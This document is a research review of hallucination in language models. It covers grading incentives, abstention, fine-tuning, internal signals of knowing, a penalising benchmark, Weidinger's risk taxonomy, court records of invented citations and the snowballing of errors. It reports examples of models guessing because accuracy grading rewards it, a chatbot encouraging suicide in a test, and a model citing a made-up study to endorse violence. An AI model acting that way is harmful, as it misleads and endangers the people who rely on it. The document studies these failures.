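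Accuracy scores can also penalize methods that reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on the four leading models in their SimpleQA test, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers, but their correct answers also fell, by 10 and 7 percentage points respectively. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, even though it improves all four models' scores when a point is deducted for each error.

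Telling the models about the penalty helped, and they nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Yet without the double check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. We would expect this from models that developers had selected for accuracy, but it would also happen if models were bad at estimating their own chances of being right, whatever the grading. The paper establishes that the incentive to guess exists. Training the same model under both kinds of grading would settle how much the incentive matters, but the paper does not include that experiment.

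Kalai and colleagues also concede that open rubrics are somewhat artificial, since people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could learn to abstain when unsure in tests with a stated penalty for wrong answers and still guess in ordinary conversation.

### What fine-tuning on new facts does

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. These examples pair questions with good answers, and some of the answers will contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Those answers train the model to state things that the information in its weights does not support.

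In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues sorted factual questions by whether PaLM 2-M, a Google model, could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it made more mistakes on other questions, roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. Stopping the training early prevented most of these additional mistakes.

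*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) isolates the cause more cleanly by training a model on a mixture of known and new facts and testing it on other facts held out of the training. During the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers repeated the training without any new facts, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed stable, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

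The likely mechanism is interference, in which storing new facts disturbs old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on facts about new individuals. Their performance on the individuals from pretraining dropped quickly, while they learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old examples into the training data only partly helped. The models also became overconfident about people they had never encountered as soon as they began to learn about others.

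Much of this work uses "hallucination" in a narrow sense, counting a model as hallucinating more when it wrongly answers a question it used to answer correctly. Interference can explain why the old answer is gone, but not why the model gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers paired with such questions in their fine-tuning data. If those answers were confident statements of fact, the model learns to make confident statements. Examples that answer such questions with "I don't know" should therefore teach it to abstain.

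Most proposed remedies aim to limit fine-tuning to what the model already knows. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) treats several of them as approximations of this ideal and compares them in a single set-up. Filtering a whole training set is laborious, so *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* tests KnownPatch, which instead adds a small number of known facts late in training. The paper reports that this reduces the tendency to hallucinate.

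Prereq-Tune, a method presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, keeps the new facts but separates learning them from learning to answer. It uses two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to the model. The first adapter learns the facts that the fine-tuning examples require. It is then frozen while the second learns the task, with little need to learn the facts as well. After training, the developer removes the first adapter. The model should then answer from the knowledge it still has. The researchers reported more factual output than with ordinary fine-tuning, both on short questions and in longer texts.

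These results matter when choosing between grounding and the most obvious alternative, training the missing facts into the model. Fine-tuning can add facts, but it risks losing existing ones. Putting a document in the context avoids that risk because it leaves the weights unchanged.

### Signals of knowing inside the model

A model can abstain sensibly only if something in its computation tracks whether it has the fact, and there is now good evidence that something does. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict their probability of answering a question correctly before giving any particular answer. The predictions were informative, though less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

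Two years later, *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando and colleagues examined the internal activity of Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, and found patterns that separated names the model could recall facts about from names it could not. The same patterns worked for films, cities, songs and sports players. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the chat version of the model refuse questions about familiar subjects, and strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent details about unfamiliar ones.

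The most detailed account comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model from features, which are units that each respond to something recognisable, such as a famous person or a kind of question. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to a particular answer, a method called circuit tracing.

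This model declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is already active and pushes the model towards a refusal. A familiar name activates a second group, the "known entity" features, which suppress the first. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, because nothing suppresses the default. To check that the "known entity" features controlled the outcome, the researchers switched them on while asking about Batkin. The model then answered, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

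The same thing can happen without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall any of his papers, so it produced a plausible title instead. The signal apparently tracks whether the model recognises a name, which is only a rough guide to whether it has learned the fact in question. If so, the model should be most likely to guess about half-familiar people and places, since it refuses when a subject is completely unknown and has usually learned the facts about very famous ones.

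The study covered a handful of prompts in one model. The stand-in only approximates the original model, and the researchers reported that their method satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their intervention with Batkin is still strong evidence that the circuit exists, because changing the features changed the answer as predicted. It is not known how often the circuit causes hallucinations in ordinary use.

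### What happened when a benchmark penalised wrong answers

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that deducts points for errors. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models worked without documents or tools. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

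The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a model that answered 90% of questions correctly and 9% incorrectly, and left 1% unanswered, would have a hallucination rate of 90%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* found that only three models scored above zero when the benchmark launched, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place despite a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The new model scored well because it knew more, but it was no better at abstaining.

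Scores have risen a great deal since then, even though version 1.1, from October 2026, lowered most models' scores by dropping questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its score gives a rough breakdown of its answers. The table compares the two models and shows what the same answers would have scored under two other penalties.

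| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partial or no answer | about 37% | about 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (the benchmark's own) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Under ordinary grading, Fable 5.1 would win comfortably. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it would score barely higher than a program that never answered, although it might well abstain more if the question stated that penalty.

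A penalty of 1 does not always favour caution. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2%, up from 65.4%), but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6%, up from 63.6%). Correct and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the two models' scores were level.

Google's models changed most. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Argon, released in September 2026, had a rate of 4%, the lowest on the new version of the benchmark. The questions differ slightly between versions, but that could hardly explain such a large drop. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's rise on the firm's general Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations.

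Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience as one of the nine tests that make up that index, so a developer can now raise a model's rank on a prominent leaderboard by teaching it to abstain. The firm has also built a multiple-choice version, with an option to decline, of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks in Kalai's survey. Both steps are close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended. The timing fits their theory, though Google may have had other reasons to make its models more cautious.

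### Could abstention replace grounding?

Abstention can prevent many of the false statements that grounding is meant to prevent, and it needs no documents, but it leaves questions unanswered. Carbon leaves over a third of the AA-Omniscience questions without a full answer. Argon is not among the three top scorers, so its score is at most 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, it therefore answers fewer than half of the questions correctly and leaves about half or more without a full answer.

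When Gemini 3 Pro abstained after giving two inconsistent answers, it avoided 19 wrong answers for every 10 correct ones it gave up. This tradeoff may be poor for trivia questions, but it is good for questions about drug doses.

Grounding can recover many of these answers. The AA-Omniscience questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources, so a document with the answer should exist for nearly all of them. A model that would otherwise decline may be able to answer if it has the right page in its context. Grounding helps most with information that was never in the training data. For example, a perfectly cautious model without access to a company's staff handbook would have to decline every question about that company's leave policy.

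Abstention also fails when the model is confident and wrong, for example because it learned a popular myth or a fact that has since changed. And it gives readers no way to check the answers the model does give.

Grounded models still need to be able to abstain, because ordinary grading still favors guessing when a search finds nothing useful. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model predicted a higher chance of answering correctly when a relevant source was in its context. A system could search when this prediction is low, and decline to answer only if it stays low after the search.

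## The harms of false output in Weidinger's risk taxonomy

The second step in the case for grounding is that invented content can do harm, although much of it is as harmless as getting a stranger's birthday wrong usually is. The 2021 catalogue of risks by Weidinger and colleagues describes when false output matters and places it among many other problems with language models. The evidence of harm gathered since then is strongest for invented citations.

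### Six areas and 21 risks

Weidinger and colleagues wanted to help organisations that work on language models make responsible decisions, to inform public debate, and to guide researchers working on remedies. They collected possible risks from research in fields such as AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics and gender studies, from news stories and civil society reports, and from their own experience. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter conference version, describes the method in more detail. DeepMind's researchers held workshops to foresee problems that had not yet appeared, then searched the literature for anything they had missed.

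The 2021 version sorts 21 risks into six areas.

| Risk area | What goes wrong | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training data | 4 |
| Information hazards | The model gives out private or dangerous information that is true | 3 |
| Misinformation harms | People believe false, misleading or poor information from the model | 3 |
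| Malicious uses | People use the model to do harm on purpose | 4 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People trust a chatbot too much or treat it as human | 3 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Benefits and costs fall unevenly, and running models uses energy | 4 |

Each risk is labeled "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, or "anticipated" if it seemed likely enough to deserve attention. All three misinformation risks are observed, while all four malicious uses were only anticipated in 2021.

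The first label does not necessarily mean that anyone was harmed. The main evidence for medical harm came from medical practitioners who tested a chatbot built on GPT-3 with an invented patient. When the patient asked about suicide, the chatbot encouraged it. The practitioners observed dangerous output, but no real patient was involved.

Weidinger and colleagues left out models that combine language with vision or robotics, abilities they thought were several years away, and harms from training models, such as poor working conditions for data labelers. They also did not weigh the risks against the benefits. The taxonomy is good evidence that false output can do harm in several ways, but it does not estimate how often this happens or whether people would be better off without the model.

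### Three ways false output does harm

In the misinformation area, Weidinger and colleagues judge truth mainly by whether a statement matches the facts, so the harms there come from factual errors. A faithful summary of a false document can therefore cause these harms, but a faithfulness error that happens to be true does not.

The first risk is that people come to hold false beliefs. In the example, a user asks how traffic rules differ between the UK and India, and the model answers that cars drive on the left in India and on the right in the UK. The part about India is true, which may make the rest more convincing. Answers like this can also strengthen someone's existing unfounded opinion, and so increase polarisation. Weidinger and colleagues fear that if this happens to enough people, society may lose trust in shared information and democratic decisions may suffer. They also describe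 a special case of this risk, in which a model presents a majority opinion as fact.

Material harm is the second risk, and Weidinger et al. expect the worst of it in medicine and law. A user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and asks whether this is dangerous. The model replies that it is probably a hangover, although these are symptoms of an aneurysm, which needs emergency care. Bad legal advice about which drugs or weapons people may own could lead someone to commit a crime unknowingly. Errors on subjects that don't sound sensitive can also cause harm, and a tourist who believed the answer about British roads could cause a crash. A true answer can mislead just as badly if it leaves out a critical fact. A test of grounding that checks only for unsupported statements would miss that omission, which is a good reason for Lee's stricter condition that a response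 contain every fact the answer needs.

Third, a model may lead people to do something unethical or illegal that they had not intended. For example, a man says that he and his wife never stop fighting, and the model cites a made-up study, "recent research (VanDjik, 2021)", to tell him that "physical escalation" helps in 65% of cases. A document search could expose the false citation, but a model could give the same terrible advice without citing anything, and supplying it with facts would not necessarily prevent that. The supporting evidence is also thin, consisting mostly of tests in which GPT-3 and similar models were poor at predicting people's ethical judgements. The 2022 version makes this risk part of the second.

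### What courts and journals have recorded

Courts have since produced the best record of harm from invented citations. In 2023 a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Two years later Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began a public database of court cases involving hallucinated material. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material.

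The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's own page listed 1,398 cases in early May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 in late November. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate UK tracker, described by the barrister Matthew Lee in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

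Many cases end with a warning, but some have serious consequences, including for people who did not use the AI. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. An appeals court in Iowa treated issues as waived because a litigant without a lawyer had cited no valid authority for them. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI. According to Bloomberg Government, judges also complain that invented cases distract them from the merits.

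Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed such documents had most often used chatbots. But some entries in the database name products made for legal research. In *Chaney v. Transdev Services*, for example, a lawyer who had used LexisNexis+ Protégé cited three nonexistent cases and had to pay $2,500. The entry does not record how those cases got into the filing, so it is weak evidence about the product.

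Charlotin himself does not think this is a major problem. He told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered", which seems fair given how many documents courts receive. But the database can include only errors that somebody noticed and a court then discussed, so the true number must be higher. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers.

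Medical harm is harder to count, because cases of patients following bad advice seldom lead to a public ruling. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with access to an AI system checked facts significantly less when they answered medical questions, and did worse, though a lower score is not evidence of injury. People may also be more careful about their health than about other subjects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, and found that people were sceptical of the medical answers whatever signs of reliability came with them.

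The closest evidence for the loss of shared trust is Yin's audit, which found many invented references in scientific papers from 2025. They were especially common in fields that had taken up AI quickly and in papers by small teams and early-career researchers. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them. The audit shows that false material has entered a body of knowledge that people rely on, but it did not measure whether they trust that knowledge less as a result.

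### Is a more accurate model more hazardous?

Weidinger and colleagues write that a model that is right 99% of the time is arguably a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time. People would probably come to rely heavily on the more accurate model, so its mistakes would have more serious consequences. If this is correct, it complicates the case for grounding, which is supposed to make models more accurate.

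The argument can be checked with some simple arithmetic. The total harm from wrong answers is roughly

questions asked × share answered wrongly × chance that the user accepts a wrong answer × cost of acting on it

The 99% model gives one wrong answer in a hundred, and the 50% model gives fifty. The more accurate model does more harm only if the other three factors together are more than 50 times as large for it as for the 50% model.

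Greater willingness to accept wrong answers probably cannot account for much of that. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. It got only 46 of them right. People given one form of help adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right, and 61% of the time when it was wrong. So people already accepted most of the errors of a model that was wrong more often than not. Even if they accepted every error from a better model, that would multiply the harm by only about 1.6. The remaining factor of 30 or so would have to come from asking more questions, or from asking questions where mistakes cost more. (The participants may not have realised how inaccurate the model was on these questions. If they had, they might have accepted far fewer errors, and the argument would look stronger.)

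A factor of 30 is conceivable. Hardly anyone would let a model that was wrong half the time draft a court filing or work out a drug dose, but many people might use one that was right 99% of the time for both. The argument is therefore most plausible where a model is accurate enough that people stop checking its output but still makes too many errors for what is at stake.

People can also rely on a model too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams answered questions with help from AI. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they started with the right answer, but they missed 3.9% of their chances to let the AI correct them. These results are only partly reassuring, because the teams began with an answer of their own, while people often ask a chatbot because they have none. The teams also tended to keep a wrong answer when one AI confirmed it, missing 64.5% of their chances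 to be corrected.

Court filings provide a rough real-world test of whether better models do more harm because people rely on them more. Lawyers' use of AI has been growing, and Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Yet the number of cases, which had been rising, fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools.

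There are two reasons to be cautious about this decline. First, the recent quarters may still rise, because Charlotin seems to add many cases late. The quarterly figures, together with 117 cases so far in the fourth quarter, imply that 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, but the database held 712 at the end of 2025. Second, the errors may be getting harder to detect. Hicks describes AI-written briefs that rely on decisions another court has set aside, or cite a real case for a point it does not make. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but finding these mistakes takes careful reading, so the database would record fewer errors if such mistakes replaced invented cases.

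None of these studies tested the question directly by varying a model's accuracy while keeping everything else the same. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) suggests that people using a more accurate system might accept all its advice, so they would get better results but still be unable to tell good advice from bad. Both sides of the argument could then be right, because there would be fewer errors overall but people would be less likely to catch those that remain.

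Weidinger and colleagues drop the comparison from the main text of the 2022 version. They argue instead that better output on some tasks may lead users to believe misinformation on others. This claim is easier to defend because it can be true even if the better model does no more harm in total.

### Do citations make people check?

Grounding may help with over-reliance, because a model that works from documents can cite them, and a reader who opens a cited document may catch a mistake in the model's output. But this protects only readers who check the sources, and experiments suggest that most do not.

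Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The researchers found the links with a Google search after the model had written its answer, so the citations could not have improved the answer. For some participants, they replaced these links with random ones from other people's questions.

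Citations still raised trust, and five links raised it no more than one did. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones, but participants still trusted answers with random links more than answers with none. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), even though holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. Those who checked trusted the answer less, but this does not prove that checking lowers trust, because people may check when they already have doubts.

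A later study of commercial chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), found similar results. Even ChatGPT's users, the most active, hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on about 12%. Users were highly satisfied with most systems, including some with less accurate references.

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, most said they check answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. The same team ran an experiment comparing several ways to signal reliability, including source labels and confidence percentages. These signals had small effects on what people thought of an answer, and the effects vanished once people learned whether it was correct. Some signals may discourage checking. One of the team's eight interviewees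 took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

Readers do better when they can see the evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested how accurately people judged whether statements were true with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker, on items where the AI was not very confident. When people saw search results and the evidence the AI had gathered, but not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the items the AI had judged correctly. On the items it had got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% they achieved without help. No other kind of help in the study was both useful when the AI was right and harmless when it was wrong.

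Developers seem more likely to protect readers by showing the source passage beside a grounded answer than by giving a numbered link, which mostly reassures readers. *When Should I Trust This?* cites earlier work in which people engaged more with sources when a drop-down button showed the evidence on the same page.

### Where the taxonomy supports grounding

The 2022 version is more useful than the original to anyone arguing for grounding, because it discusses remedies under each observed risk. For misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues suggest having models cite sources for their statements as they write, and building models that retrieve information from a separate collection. Their examples are the work of Borgeaud and colleagues, who separated a language model from the body of text it draws on, and WebGPT, which Nakano and colleagues built to search the web and cite what it finds. Weidinger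 and colleagues report that this improved WebGPT's performance.

Weidinger et al. recommend retrieval for two other risks. One is that a model will preserve the social norms from when its training data was collected. Their example of changing language is the word "queer", which people once used as a slur and others later reclaimed. Retrieval can help because developers can update a separate collection of documents more easily than they can retrain a model. The other risk is energy use, which retrieval can reduce because a model that looks things up can be smaller. But they warn that more efficient models may encourage people to build and run more of them, in which case total energy use would not fall.

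Weidinger and colleagues offer limited support for grounding. They propose retrieval as one of several remedies for misinformation, alongside larger models, careful release and better norms in the field, but do not compare how well these work. For sensitive subjects, they suggest that a model might abstain from answering. They also write that in very high-stakes fields it may be impossible to give the necessary assurances about a language model, which would rule out some applications.

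### Risks that grounding leaves in place

Retrieval is a proposed remedy for at most five of the 21 risks in the 2021 version of the taxonomy: the three misinformation risks, outdated norms and energy use. Giving a model accurate documents does little to stop it from writing insults or from working worse in Javanese than in English. It also does not protect the income of writers whose style the model can imitate, or improve the jobs of people who work alongside the model.

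Retrieval could make some risks worse. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a remedy for one problem can aggravate another. They cite filters for toxic language, which wrongly flag text by marginalised groups more often than other text. They do not apply the warning to retrieval, but their examples suggest how it might apply.

- **Privacy.** In one example, a user asks for a woman's address and telephone number, and the model reveals her home address, which it learned from its training data. A model that searches the web could find an address that was never in its weights.
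- **Fraud.** Another example is a scam email to "Susan" from someone posing as a relative, who proposes concert tickets as a joint birthday present. True details about Susan's family, placed in the context beforehand, would make that email more convincing.
- **Disinformation.** Campaigns often exploit current events, so Weidinger and colleagues expect more danger from models trained on recent information. Access to today's news through a search might have the same effect.

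Information hazards complicate any simple link between grounding and safety, because they come from true statements, such as those that reveal a trade secret or a real security flaw. A model that reproduces its sources more accurately will also reproduce this information more accurately.

Later researchers have classified the harms differently. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, arranged by whether they affect individuals, society or the natural world. They began their search with eight papers, including Weidinger's from 2022. They describe unreliable performance and misinformation as separate topics in the literature, so a single false answer might count as a technical fault in one paper and a social harm in another.

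They criticise international efforts on AI, such as the UK's AI Safety Summit, for dwelling on speculative catastrophes while neglecting harms that are already happening. This objection hardly applies to Weidinger and colleagues, who deliberately left out superintelligence. The critics also argue that what counts as a risk depends on who is judging, which is true of any list of risks. Their example is biased software for screening job applicants. The company that uses it may worry about its reputation, while civil society groups worry about the applicants' rights. Similarly, when a court filing cites an invented case, the lawyer may pay a fine, the client may lose an argument and the judge loses time, but the taxonomy puts all of this under one entry.

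Some harms also belong to more than one area. Yin found that invented references disproportionately credited men and already prominent scholars. These references are misinformation, but they also distribute recognition unfairly, which is a form of discrimination. A model that cited only papers it had retrieved would avoid the unfairness caused by invented references, although its search might still favour well-known names.

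## How facts placed in the prompt steer the text that follows

Relevant facts in the context make a model less likely to invent things, which is the third step in the case for grounding. The usual explanation is that these facts keep the text that follows sensible. Each word a model writes becomes context for the next, so a fact that prevents one early mistake may also prevent later ones that would have followed from it. The direct effect of the facts follows from how models compute probabilities, but the indirect effect on later mistakes depends on how often one mistake leads to another, which researchers have disputed since at least 2019.

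### What the supplied facts change

The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. When a user sends a request, x, along with some facts, k, each of those probabilities depends on both:

p(w₁, …, wₙ | x, k) = p(w₁ | x, k) × p(w₂ | x, k, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | x, k, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Because k appears in every factor, the facts can affect the last token as well as the first.

Suppose a user asks for a biography of Marta Solberg, an imaginary Norwegian chemist, and the text so far ends with "She was born in". The probabilities for the next word might look like this (the figures are invented).

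| Next word | Request only | Request plus "Solberg was born in Tromsø" |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Bergen | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Tromsø | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Anything else | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Without the fact in the prompt, the preceding text indicates that a Norwegian town should come next but not which one, so the model gives the big cities higher probabilities. Adding the fact moves nearly all of the probability to Tromsø. At many other steps, the fact changes almost nothing because grammar already determines the next word.

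Facts in the prompt also influence details they don't state. If the user supplied nothing about Solberg's education, the word "Tromsø" will still make the University of Tromsø more likely when the model names a university. The model is still guessing, though its guess is better than it would be without the word. Such associations can also mislead. In an example from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John" and so makes a false continuation more likely.

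If the model had no facts and picked "Oslo", every later factor would be conditioned on that word. The formula treats the model's own mistake the same way as a true statement in the request.

### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether a wrong answer leads a model to make further false claims that it would otherwise reject. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

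- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (always yes);
- whether a US state ever had a senator who attended a particular university (always no);
- whether a traveller can get from one city to another, given a list of 12 flights (always no).

These questions take several steps to work out, but models tended to answer first and explain afterwards. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time. When asked whether 9677 is prime, it wrongly answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

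The team gave each model its own false claims in this way. The results below include a third model, which they added in the 2024 conference version.

| Model | Wrong answers | False claims the model rejected when asked separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 94% |

Missing knowledge therefore does not explain most of these false claims. But the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because all the questions in a set had the same correct answer. A model that tends to call large numbers composite would fail nearly the whole first set. The rejection rates may also be too high. The correct answer for a false claim is always "no", so a model biased towards "no" would reject many claims without checking them.

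Telling the models to think step by step cut GPT-3.5's error rate to 9% and GPT-4's to 4%, but it did not reliably help Llama 2. When Zhang and colleagues combined three problems in one question, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got more than half of the questions wrong even with this instruction, and over 65% of those errors snowballed.

Many current models reason before they answer, so their first word is less likely to commit them to a particular answer. But *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes cases in which a model states a false fact partway through its reasoning even though it has the correct one in its weights. It reports that such cases are very common among the hallucinations of reasoning models.

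### The dispute over exposure bias

Zhang and colleagues think snowballing probably results from exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but in use it predicts from its own output, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in its training data.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the formal version of this worry to 2015 work by Bengio and colleagues. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, gave a stark version in 2023, arguing that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens.

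This formula assumes that errors are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* points out that they are not, since a model can refer back to everything it has written, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall as a text goes on. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) had already found that the mismatch did only limited damage, which did not grow as the text got longer, and that the models seemed able to recover.

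According to *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026), researchers linked exposure bias to hallucination in machine translation in 2020, and others compared exposure bias to the compounding errors of imitation learning in 2022. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still takes the pessimistic view that every token after a model's first error depends on corrupted text.

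Both sides may be right about different kinds of error. The 2019 study measured the quality, diversity and consistency of text rather than its truth. An awkward sentence does little to stop the next one from being fluent, but a false fact is more likely to affect later sentences. For example, a biography that wrongly says Solberg was born in Oslo will read more smoothly if it also says she went to school there.

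Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of a long context. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They then altered the models' earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but got worse when it contained errors.

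The dictionary is seed knowledge that contained every number the models needed. Yet when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller ones, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A model that is given facts doesn't have to recall them, but it can still make mistakes in using them.

### A biography of ten facts

An example with invented numbers shows how much the spread of errors might matter. A model writes a biography that states ten facts. Each fact is right with probability 0.9 until the first error, and with probability 0.6 after that. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

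The probability that no error has occurred before fact number i is 0.9^(i−1), so that fact is right with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9^(i−1). Summing over the ten facts gives about 8.0 right on average. Now suppose seed facts raise the 0.9 to 0.98 and leave the 0.6 unchanged.

| | Without seed facts | With seed facts |
|---|---|---|
| All ten facts right | 35% | 82% |
| Average number right | 8.0 | 9.5 |
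| Average number right if errors did not spread | 9.0 | 9.8 |

The seed facts add about 1.5 correct facts. The last row shows that 0.8 of this gain would occur even if errors never spread. The other 0.7 comes from stopping errors that would have led to more errors.

The example probably exaggerates the second part, because it makes errors four times as likely after the first one (0.4 instead of 0.1). Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in long factual answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported, and the ratio rose with model size. With a ratio of 1.71, the averages in the example become 8.8 and 9.8, so seed facts add about 1.0 correct facts, of which 0.8 is the direct effect. On these figures, most of the benefit comes from the seed facts themselves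 and much less from their effect on the text that follows.

Unsupported claims also became more common towards the end of an answer. On one benchmark, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%. Qwen3-32B was far more accurate at both points, although Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. Some of the rise may occur because answers tend to begin with the best-known facts.

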